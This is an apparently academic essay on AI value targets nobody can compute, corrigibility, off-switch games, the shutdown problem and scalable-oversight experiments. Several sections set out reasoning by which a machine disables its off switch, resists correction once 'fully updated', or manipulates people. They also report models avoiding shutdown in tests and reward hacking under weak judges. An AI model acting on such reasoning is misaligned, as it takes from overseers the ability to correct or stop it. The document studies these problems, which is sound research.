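On her account, a person can use a principle in a narrow sense if the principle prescribes actions because they have a certain feature, and the person believes that they could perform some particular action with that feature. Those beliefs may be false, but they must lead the person to that action if the person knows what the principle prescribes and wants to work out what to do from it. In Smith's example, John wants to give his wife a card on their wedding anniversary, which he thinks is today but is actually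 next week. He can use his rule in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense, which also requires that he is able to perform the action and that it really would follow the rule.

This account answers a puzzle that Eugene Bales (1971) raised in *Act-utilitarianism*. Anyone can derive from utilitarianism the instruction to perform whichever action would maximise utility, but this doesn't help someone who can't tell which action that is. Similarly, Rosa can tell herself to choose the hospital budget that the deliberators would choose. But to use the definition in Smith's sense, she has to believe of a particular budget that they would choose it.

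Smith doesn't think high confidence is enough. Peter Graham (2019), reviewing her book *Making Morality Work*, thinks this is too strict. In his example, a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing, and otherwise has no effect. A utilitarian could surely use the theory to decide to press it. Graham seems right about this case, but it is easy because pressing the button can't make things worse. Suppose instead that one budget has a 60% chance of being the deliberators' choice, but would be much worse than the other if it isn't. Rosa then needs to know more than their definition and that percentage.

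Smith considers whether people who can't use a principle should revise it, keep it and accept that they are too ignorant to apply it, or keep it and add simpler guides for making decisions. For people with false beliefs, she recommends keeping the principle, because no plausible principle could guarantee that they would act correctly. For people who are uncertain, she recommends adding guides.

The guides form a hierarchy, with the principle itself at the top and the advice to maximise expected moral value second. Lower guides require less knowledge, and the lowest permits anything. People should follow the highest guide they can use. But they may also be unsure how to rank the guides, so Smith adds rules for ranking them, further rules for ranking those rules, and so on until a person reaches a level where she has no doubts. Graham suspects that people become less certain as the questions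 become more abstract, in which case many would never reach such a level.

Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argues that no moral theory is usable by everyone in the sense that matters most for action, even if they know all the moral facts. He thinks we should expect this if the question of what to do is not factual. If so, the argument from usability leads back to something like Armstrong's view, in which people eventually have to make a choice that no further discovery would settle.

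### Why expected utility is no easier

Many utilitarians reply to Hudson's complaint by recommending the action with the highest expected utility. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), Fred Feldman uses an example from Frank Jackson to explain why this reply is attractive. Dr. Jill can give a patient drug A, B or C. B will cure him with unpleasant side effects (worth 75). One of A and C will cure him completely (worth 100) and the other will kill him (worth −100), but she doesn't know which. Giving him nothing is worth −50.

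Prescribing whichever of A or C is the cure has the highest actual utility. If A and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. The expected utility of B is 75, so Dr. Jill should prescribe B, which is also what most people would recommend.

Feldman objects that the calculation is easy only because the example leaves out nearly all the possible treatments and outcomes. At least 24,000 prescription drugs were available in the United States when he wrote, which makes about 288 million possible pairs, before considering doses. Each choice could lead to thousands of futures, including one in which the patient feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. To find the expected utility of a single choice, Dr. Jill would need the value and probability of every future it could lead to. Even if only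 her own opinions counted, she would have no opinion about most of these futures.

Calculating actual utility requires knowing what each choice would lead to and how good that would be, while calculating expected utility requires knowing the value and probability of every possible outcome. Feldman therefore concludes that the expected utility principle, which is supposed to be the practical one, is even harder to apply. Some of its defenders say that rough estimates are enough, and *The Cluelessness Objection* suggests following simple rules of thumb that generally do well. Feldman answers that defenders of actual utility could equally well allow guesses and rough methods.

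This answer seems too quick. If Dr. Jill guesses which drug has the highest actual utility, she will choose A or C, because she knows that B isn't the best. If she roughly estimates expected utility instead, she will choose B. The two principles can therefore lead to different choices even when people apply both roughly. But Feldman is right that exact expected utility is also an unactionable standard, so a designer who tells a machine to maximise the expected value of the deliberators' verdict has not yet given it a feasible procedure.

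He thinks different situations call for different replacements, which could be asking an expert, following conventional morality, tossing a coin or, occasionally, doing the calculation. He also denies that maximising expected utility always makes someone blameless. A drunken doctor who grabs a bottle at random may happen to pick the treatment with the highest expected utility. A careful doctor may choose the wrong one because a burst of solar radiation has disrupted her calculator.

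### A standard need not be a method

Bales had defended utilitarianism differently, arguing that critics who complain that it is hard to apply confuse an account of what makes actions right with a method for deciding what to do. An action can be right because it produces the most utility even if nobody can identify it. Similarly, a ranking can be best under Kemeny's rule even if nobody has time to find it.

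Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, used a similar distinction to answer the charge that a morality based on consequences defeats itself by alienating people from what they care about. He described a "sophisticated consequentialist" who, according to *The Alienation Objection*, is committed to a life that actually has good consequences but isn't especially concerned with thinking in terms of them. A nurse might do more good by caring directly about her patients than by calculating the effects of each conversation. Her way of making decisions could be right by a standard she seldom thinks about.

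This is a good reply to someone who thinks that a standard must be false if people can't apply it. Smith's view has the same structure, with a standard at the top and usable guides below. Feldman's objection also applies to a standard combined with expected utility as the method, since people still couldn't carry out the method. People also need some reason to think that their chosen method does well by the standard. Coppersmith and colleagues gave such a reason for the Borda order by proving a limit on the number of disagreements. The nurse may have one from years of experience with patients, but nobody has experience of what people would conclude after ten thousand years.

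### How hard ethical decisions are to compute

Feldman's argument relies on a vivid description of how much Dr. Jill would have to know. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives mathematical results for some of the same difficulties. It begins with a machine that can instantly find out how good any plan would be. If the machine only has to choose one action, it can check them all quickly. If it can combine any number of actions, and the value of a plan is not just the sum of its parts, thirty possible actions give 1,073,741,823 plans, which would take about 34 years to check at one plan a second. If the values follow no known pattern, the machine can't safely skip any plan, because that plan might be the best.

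The order of the actions can matter too. Four actions give 15 plans if order is irrelevant and 64 if it isn't. Ten actions give 1,023 and 9,864,100. Limiting the length of a plan greatly reduces these numbers. With thirty actions and at most two in each plan, there are only 465 plans if order doesn't matter. A machine could check these easily, but it would miss any good plan that needed more than two actions.

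Real machines also have to estimate consequences. Stenseke gives the example of a runaway trolley, where the chance of an accident depends on the weather, whether it is a public holiday, how many operators are on duty and how stressed they are. A Bayesian network is a diagram of such connections and their probabilities. Calculating an exact probability from an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. The calculation is quick for some simple networks, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before, but a designer who simplifies a network to save time may leave out a connection that matters. Many general planning problems are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as any problem a judge could settle with the help of two opposed advisers of unlimited power.

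Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this if "perfect" means finding the best answer in every possible case within a practical time. Like the results on Kemeny's rule, they don't show how often the hard cases arise. A hospital with four possible reforms has only 64 plans to compare, even if the order of the reforms matters, and its main difficulty would be working out each plan's consequences.

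His results also make it harder to reject a principle just because people can't always apply it. He finds similar problems for rule-based ethics and for virtue ethics, where a machine has to learn good behaviour from experience. If we rejected every principle that didn't give a quick answer in every case, we would have hardly any left. It would be more reasonable to require that a principle help often enough, but even an unactionable definition might meet that requirement in some situations.

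### What each side still has to explain

If designers set the definition aside, they need another way to judge which proxy is better. Suppose a hospital defines a good result as a high satisfaction score, and its machine raises the scores by overprescribing painkillers. By that definition, nothing has gone wrong. Armstrong would ask whether the hospital's definition was good, and patients and nurses could answer that it wasn't, because they are confident that overprescribing is bad. Their present judgments can therefore serve as a standard, and nobody has to say what people would think after ten thousand years.

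Such a standard becomes less useful when people disagree or have no settled opinion. They may suspect that they would judge a new technology differently if they understood it better. If they reject a proxy for that reason, they are appealing to what they would think after more reflection. They can do so without believing that reflection would ever end or that everyone would reach the same conclusion, but they need to explain why a somewhat better-informed judgment should count for more than their current one. That explanation may also be a reason to care about much longer reflection.

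People who keep the definition have to explain how it can affect a decision. Sometimes this is easy. If two budgets are identical except that one also keeps a clinic open at no extra cost, almost any plausible verdict would favour the one with the clinic, so Rosa can be confident of the answer without predicting the discussion. But she would probably have made the same choice if she had never heard of the deliberators.

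The definition helps less when plausible verdicts conflict. Two designers who accept it may still disagree about whether the deliberators would put patients' freedom before their health, and so build machines that make opposite choices. Unless the designers can find evidence about how prolonged reflection changes people's views, they cannot use the definition to choose between the machines.

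## Whether this uncertainty makes a machine defer to people

Designers who can't tell which of two machines better serves their definition might still release one if they could count on correcting it later. Some researchers hope that the machine's own uncertainty will make this possible. A machine that knows it may be wrong about its target has a reason to defer to people by leaving decisions to them, including whether to switch it off. Researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

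A machine that is sure of its goal has an incentive to resist being switched off. If its goal is to fetch coffee, being switched off on the way would make it fail, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a utility of 0.

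Suppose Rosa's machine has a plan for the hospital that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If Rosa knows whether the plan is good, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected harm that Rosa prevents.

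Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never the worse choice if the person always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, but even if it were 99% sure of the plan, waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.8. This result is much like Good's theorem about free information, because Rosa's decision tells the machine whether the plan is good.

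The gain disappears if her decision doesn't depend on the plan's value. If Rosa decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the machine would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch.

Designers can't solve this just by making the machine extremely unsure. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions. The theorem also assumes that the machine is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes as a difficult open problem.

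### When the person has to calculate too

In the original game, Rosa knows the plan's value because the utility function is her own. Now suppose the plan is worth +10 if the hundred deliberators would approve of it and −10 if they wouldn't. Rosa and the machine have the same definition and the same facts, and neither can simulate the discussion. She judges the plan correctly with probability r, whether it is good or bad.

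A good plan then goes ahead with probability 0.6r and a bad one with probability 0.4(1 − r), so waiting is worth 6r − 4(1 − r) = 10r − 4. This is 5 if r is 0.9, and 1 if she is only guessing (r = 0.5). Acting is still worth 2, so waiting is better only if r is more than 0.6.

The threshold equals the machine's confidence in the plan. If the machine gives the plan a probability p of being good, with p at least 1/2, and the person is right with probability r, then acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + r − 1), so waiting is better only if r is greater than p. If further calculation makes the machine 95% sure the plan is good, it will wait only for someone who is right more than 95% of the time.

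*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models human error differently. Its machine is unsure whether the person is rational, and an irrational person always makes the worse choice. In Rosa's case, this gives the same formula, with r as the probability that she is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this model of human error unrealistic.

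Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 5, Rosa is right about 88% of the time when 10 units are at stake, but only 55% of the time when 1 unit is. The assumption seems reasonable for choices about her own life. It is less convincing for the deliberators' verdict, because high stakes may make her more careful without making ten thousand years of discussion easier to predict.

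Suppose the machine can run a program that judges the plan correctly 95% of the time, and running it reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. Using the program is worth 10 × 0.95 − 4 − 0.1 = 5.4, while waiting for Rosa is worth 5 if r is 0.9. The plan has about a 97% chance of being good if the program approves it, and about a 93% chance of being bad if the program rejects it. Asking Rosa as well would add nothing, because even if her mistakes are independent of the program's, her answer couldn't change the machine's choice.

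When Rosa is the better judge, the machine has a reason to listen to her, but not necessarily to let her control the switch. If it can ask for her opinion and follow it, it also gets 5, and it can still overrule her if a later calculation is more accurate. In the original game, the machine can learn her opinion only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and then choose.

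### Imperfect reasoning and private knowledge

A machine that can't work out what its definition implies may also violate an assumption of Good's theorem. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly on whatever it learns, and correct updating is NP-hard. If there is any chance that the agent will update incorrectly, refusing free information maximises its expected utility in some situation. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that such a machine will listen to Rosa's verdict, though this doesn't show that it would often refuse.

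Neth also shows how small the advantage of deferring can be. An AI assistant thinks a hotel room is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the assistant mishears yes as no and no as yes with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so it should book without asking if e is greater than 1/82.

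The person may also lack information that the machine has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants an AI to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and the AI knows which version the deletion code works with. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

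| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer has version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs the version 1.0 code immediately and waits only when it has the other code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI does better by sometimes bypassing the user, even though the user is perfectly rational.

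Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer if it observes everything the person observes, and can always defer if the person observes everything it observes. Between these two cases, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. The result of a long calculation is much like a private observation, because Rosa has the definition but only the machine has seen what the program returned. If the machine could tell her the result in a way she could trust, as debate tries to make possible, she could make the decision just as well.

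### Taylor's models of utility uncertainty

Jessica Taylor considered several ways a machine could model a person and its own uncertainty about that person's values, but none of them made the machine corrigible. The early models all assume the person is an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility and knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

If such a person knows her utility function and knows that the machine is trying to learn it, the machine will expect her to communicate it efficiently, for example by writing it as a program. The machine would then be relying on a message that real people can't send.

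If the person whose values the machine is learning doesn't know about it, the machine has to learn by watching her, and she can't correct it. It would also have a reason to manipulate her into being what Taylor calls a "morality sensor", by putting her in informative situations such as artificial moral dilemmas. It would learn the right values only if it had a correct model of how people choose, which would have to account for the fact that they are not ideal reasoners.

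In another model, the machine can examine the person's brain, perhaps by taking it apart. The machine could then predict what she would do in many situations and would no longer need to observe her. Again, its method of inferring her values would have to be right from the start.

Taylor next supposes that the person is unsure of her own utility function. This uncertainty does not give the person authority over what the machine does. If she has no way to learn more about her utility function, the machine can maximise a weighted average of the possibilities, which is no different from maximising a known utility function. If she gradually learns about her values through moral intuitions, the machine may keep her alive to supply more of them, manipulate what she experiences, or predict her future intuitions from her brain.

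The last model comes closest to an unactionable definition. In this model, the person is also uncertain about mathematics and leaves mathematical questions to the machine. For example, she might write her true utility function as an expression containing numbers that are very hard to compute. Taylor objects that the machine would need a working method for handling logical uncertainty. Even then, the person would first have to turn the whole problem of specifying her values into a mathematical problem, which Taylor considers unrealistic.

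Christiano's 2012 definition was an attempt to do roughly that. But even if someone succeeded, this model would give the machine little reason to defer. The person leaves the calculation to the machine because it is better at calculating. Once she has given it the expression and everything the expression refers to, she has no further evidence to offer about the target, and her guesses about the answer may be much worse than the machine's.

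Christiano suggested in a comment that a machine could learn what people prefer about its behaviour as well as their ultimate values. The machine should easily learn that people would rather it accept corrections than take someone apart to find out how that person would have corrected it. Getting the same behaviour from a machine that cares only about people's ultimate values is harder. Christiano was unsure whether this was possible, and thought it might not be necessary.

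### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if people initially know more about the target than the machine does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off, and it concludes that people don't want blue paperclips.

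Suppose it now considers the other two possibilities equally likely. If making the right one is worth 100 and making the wrong one is worth nothing, a guess is worth 50. If the machine lets itself be switched off, people will pursue the right goal less efficiently and achieve 60, so being switched off is better than guessing. But the machine could also resist and find out which goal is right. If doing so loses, say, 10 of the 100, it still achieves 90, so it resists.

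Once a machine has learned everything it usefully can about its target, it no longer has a reason to defer to people. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to protect itself now.

A designer could not prevent this by making the target impossible to learn from people's behaviour. The machine defers only because it models people's actions as depending on the true target, and if they do, it can learn from those actions. If nothing can resolve its uncertainty, it will maximise the average of the remaining possible utility functions, just as it would maximise a known one.

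One reader of Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that people who shut the machine down would probably build a better one. If they could achieve 95 with the new machine's help, the original machine in the example should let them switch it off. This makes deference more plausible, provided the machine trusts its replacement.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the paperclip machine has ruled out from the beginning what people really want, which a well-designed machine should never do. He added that a machine with a slightly wrong target might still give people 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky replied that the machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thought its average estimate at that point would be far from human values under any learning rule people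 currently know how to state. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute seems to depend on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody could correct.

### Vendrov's defence and two replies

Ivan Vendrov thinks fully updated deference is a weak argument against uncertain machines because it combines two problems. He first assumes that the machine's candidates include the true utility function, and then asks whether the machine is right that being shut down would be bad by that function. If it is right, people lose by shutting it down. If it is wrong, more capable machines should make fewer such mistakes.

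In his view, the remaining dangers are that designers leave the true function out, or that competition favours machines that act effectively over machines with accurate beliefs. He doesn't claim these are easy to avoid. A commenter objected that the machine's learning rule partly determines what counts as a mistake about values, so a more capable machine with a bad rule would not necessarily correct itself.

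Vendrov's argument applies well to an unactionable definition if the definition is correct. A false belief about the deliberators' verdict is then an ordinary error that better data and more calculation should reduce. But if the designer has chosen the wrong deliberators, more calculation will make the machine more confident about the wrong verdict and less likely to let her replace it.

Rohin Shah doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling either. He has other doubts about using uncertain utility functions to control a superintelligent machine. But if those problems somehow disappeared, he thinks it would be fine for the machine to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. He describes such a machine as "aligned but not corrigible".

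Christiano thinks Yudkowsky has a good argument against the hope that uncertainty removes the need for a learning procedure that eventually finds the right values. Many researchers want machines to be corrigible because they doubt that anybody can write such a procedure, but an uncertain machine will still end up acting on whatever its procedure finds. Christiano allows that someone could still be optimistic if the machine won't reach that point for a long time. He understood Russell to think that cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that the best current method of learning values would always be good enough. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a temporary measure, or if AI did much of the cognitive science.

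He was less excited about uncertainty as a protection against the worst outcomes. People obviously don't want machines to kill everyone, and a machine that did so probably wouldn't have done it because it was unsure what people wanted.

### If the calculation never ends

If optimism depends on the end being far away, a target that nobody can fully compute looks promising. The machine will never run out of calculations that bear on its values. As people reflect, they will provide new evidence about how reflection changes minds, which the machine can use to check its forecasts. New technologies may keep raising questions on which Rosa's judgment is more reliable than the machine's. The machine's mistakes might all come from one false assumption about people, and then an objection from someone who doesn't share that assumption could be more useful than another year of computation. On this view,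 the machine could have good reasons to defer for as long as anyone needs it to.

The opposing argument is that unfinished calculation doesn't by itself give the machine a reason to defer. In a discussion with Shah, another researcher proposed looking at how much a machine expects to learn rather than how uncertain it is, and cited a theorem showing that, for one kind of learning agent, expected learning falls to zero fairly quickly. Suppose the machine is 60% sure of the plan, and neither its calculations nor Rosa's judgment can improve on that. Waiting and acting are both worth 2, so it gains nothing by deferring. It will stop calculating once the expected benefit of more computation no longer justifies the resources it uses, and act on its average estimate, much as it would if its target were permanently indeterminate. This could happen while nearly all of the calculation remains undone.

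The second case seems stronger. An uncomputable or intractable target delays the problem only as long as people are better judges than the machine on the questions it faces and the machine can't use their judgment without also giving them control. The difficulty of the calculation guarantees neither condition. That difficulty could even shorten the delay, because Rosa is only one of many forecasters of the deliberators' verdict.

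Deference may be even weaker under definitions such as QACI, which refer to people as they were before the machine existed. The answer is then already fixed, so what people want today matters only as evidence about it.

A delay of several years could still be valuable, because people could use the time to examine the machine and correct its definition. But the machine would have to let them, and it would have a reason to refuse if it expected to learn on its own what the existing definition specifies. One participant in these debates thinks people should accept this, because they can't expect a rational machine to keep letting them change its mind forever.

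### Shutdown that does not depend on doubt

Some recent research tries to make machines accept shutdown whether or not they are unsure about their values. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting several innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. If such an agent expects a better result with the button unpressed, it will try to stop people from pressing it. This can happen even when the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to.

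Thornley has since proposed agents with incomplete preferences, which would have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time before shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this approach would not require uncertainty about the agent's goal.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people make mistakes, a machine must represent its uncertainty about their utility in order to remain under their supervision. This uncertainty is not sufficient, and for shutdown they recommend giving the instruction absolute priority. The machine would consider everything else only when choosing among plans that obey the instruction. A large bonus for obedience would not be enough, because a machine that got 1,000 points for shutting down would refuse if it could get 1,001 by continuing.

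Nayebi proposes a similar ranking of priorities in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), and shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A machine can follow every correction and still do harm overall, or do good on average while ignoring people. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models oversight as a game between a person and an AI, also does not rely on uncertainty about preferences.

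Experiments on current systems don't test whether doubt about values makes a machine defer to people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad considers this weak evidence that machines would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, partly because no model in the study could do significant harm by continuing.

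A rule that gives shutdown absolute priority suits an unactionable definition because people can tell whether a machine obeyed without knowing what the deliberators would have wanted. But Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem considerably reduce performance. *The Veto Variable* also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their inferred preferences can do better than one that simply obeys. In Rosa's case, always leaving the decision to her would be worth 5 instead of 5.4. Giving up 0.4 might be reasonable to protect against a mistake in the definition, but the machine's calculation doesn't include that protection, because the machine treats the definition as correct.

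## Checking a proxy against a target nobody can compute

A machine that always lets people switch it off gives them time to look for mistakes, but they still need a way to find those mistakes. A proxy's error is the difference between its score and the score the target would give. If a proxy gives a hospital budget 70 points out of 100 and the hundred deliberators would give it 40, the proxy is off by 30. Nobody can calculate this error, because nobody can compute the deliberators' score.

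*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same obstacle in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise machines whose work people find hard to judge. People by definition struggle to evaluate the results, so they cannot easily verify that a method comes close to its target, and researchers check proxies indirectly instead.

### Hiding known answers from the judge

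Experimenters can choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from a judge, and count how often the judge is right. Most experiments on debate work this way.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judges never saw. In a debate, two language models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a tool marked the quotations that came from the text. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge could question a single model, which argued for a wrong answer half the time.

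| Help for the judge | Language models as judges | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A language model that could read the story answered 92.5% correctly. Khan and colleagues also had the models write several arguments and keep the most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy.

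Much of the benefit may have come from hiding the story from the judge, because debaters could win by quoting it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. In the six tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

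*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge was more accurate with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Even if the rule holds, finding out whether a critic is better than a judge requires known correct answers.

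Other recent experiments used people who already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, and showed them claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

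Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Language models gave mixed results as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

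Tests like these can support fairly precise conclusions about questions of the same kind. Suppose a proxy gets all of 200 randomly chosen test questions right. If its error rate on such questions were 1.5% or more, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. But the calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of questions. Somebody was able to find the answer to every test question, which is an important difference from the deliberators' verdict.

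### Weak supervisors and strong students

Machines that learn values will have to learn from people who are sometimes wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much more capable model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the capable model on correct answers. Its performance is the "ceiling", and the measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

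performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 percentage points in the gap, or half. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0.

GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues encouraged it to make confident predictions. Results were particularly poor for training reward models, the task in the study that most resembles value learning.

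*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student model that is right 60% of the time could learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%, and whether this is because each model knows things the other doesn't. Burns and colleagues similarly suggested that a capable model may already understand the task from its earlier training, so the labels only need to show it which task people have in mind.

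Later work has found several ways this can go wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report that when the data change between training and use, the simple method often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. They got much better results by combining several supervisors and learning which ones to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that when the data change in this way, confidently wrong labels can stop a student from learning at all. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed small networks mathematically and observed that when data are plentiful, a student may first correct its supervisor's mistakes and then get worse if training continues too long.

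Knowing when to stop optimising a proxy is especially hard without correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall, as in earlier experiments on overoptimisation. Adding a critic that tried to expose mistakes kept accuracy near its peak for much longer.

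The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the answers. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also made it harder for the critic to explain real mistakes.

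These experiments show that a student does not have to inherit all its supervisor's mistakes. A designer can't use them to work out how many mistakes a machine trained on Rosa's judgments has inherited, because calculating any number in the formula requires correct answers. A designer who trains a machine on budgets that Rosa can judge, then uses it on questions that only the deliberators could settle, has also made the kind of change that Jeon and colleagues found dangerous.

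### Whether verdicts settle

A designer without correct answers can still compare quick verdicts with slower ones. Suppose Rosa judges 100 pairs of budgets after an hour's thought and changes her mind about 30 of them after a week. Her quick verdicts were evidently a poor guide to her slower ones. If she changes 10 more after a month and 2 more after a year, her opinions seem to be settling.

The designer can also use the slower verdicts to test a machine's forecasts. For example, they can give the machine what Rosa said after an hour, ask it to predict what she will say after a year, and then wait to check the prediction. This tests the ability the machine would need to predict the deliberators' verdict, and nobody has to know which of Rosa's opinions is right. But the longest possible test lasts a few decades, and the machine would have to extrapolate from there to ten thousand years.

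Opinions may stop changing while still wrong, because further effort no longer helps. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and Elasky and colleagues found the same when they removed rebuttals, but the judges in both studies still made mistakes. A designer who saw only that extra rounds made little difference might have concluded that the debates were long enough to find the truth.

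More effort reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a budget deserves 50 points, but people overrate it by 8 points on average, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. The average of 100 people's scores will typically be within about 2 points of 58, and the average of 10,000 people's scores within about 0.2. The larger sample makes the result look more reliable, but it is still about 8 points too high.

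Discussion can spread errors. Carro and colleagues had panels of judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted it, even though the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. A unanimous verdict might therefore partly reflect who was in the group at the start.

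A pattern can also hold in every case anyone can check and fail in a later one. A standard formula for the number of primes below a given limit, the logarithmic integral, is too high in every case mathematicians have computed. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such case is probably near 10^316, far beyond what a computer could reach by counting.

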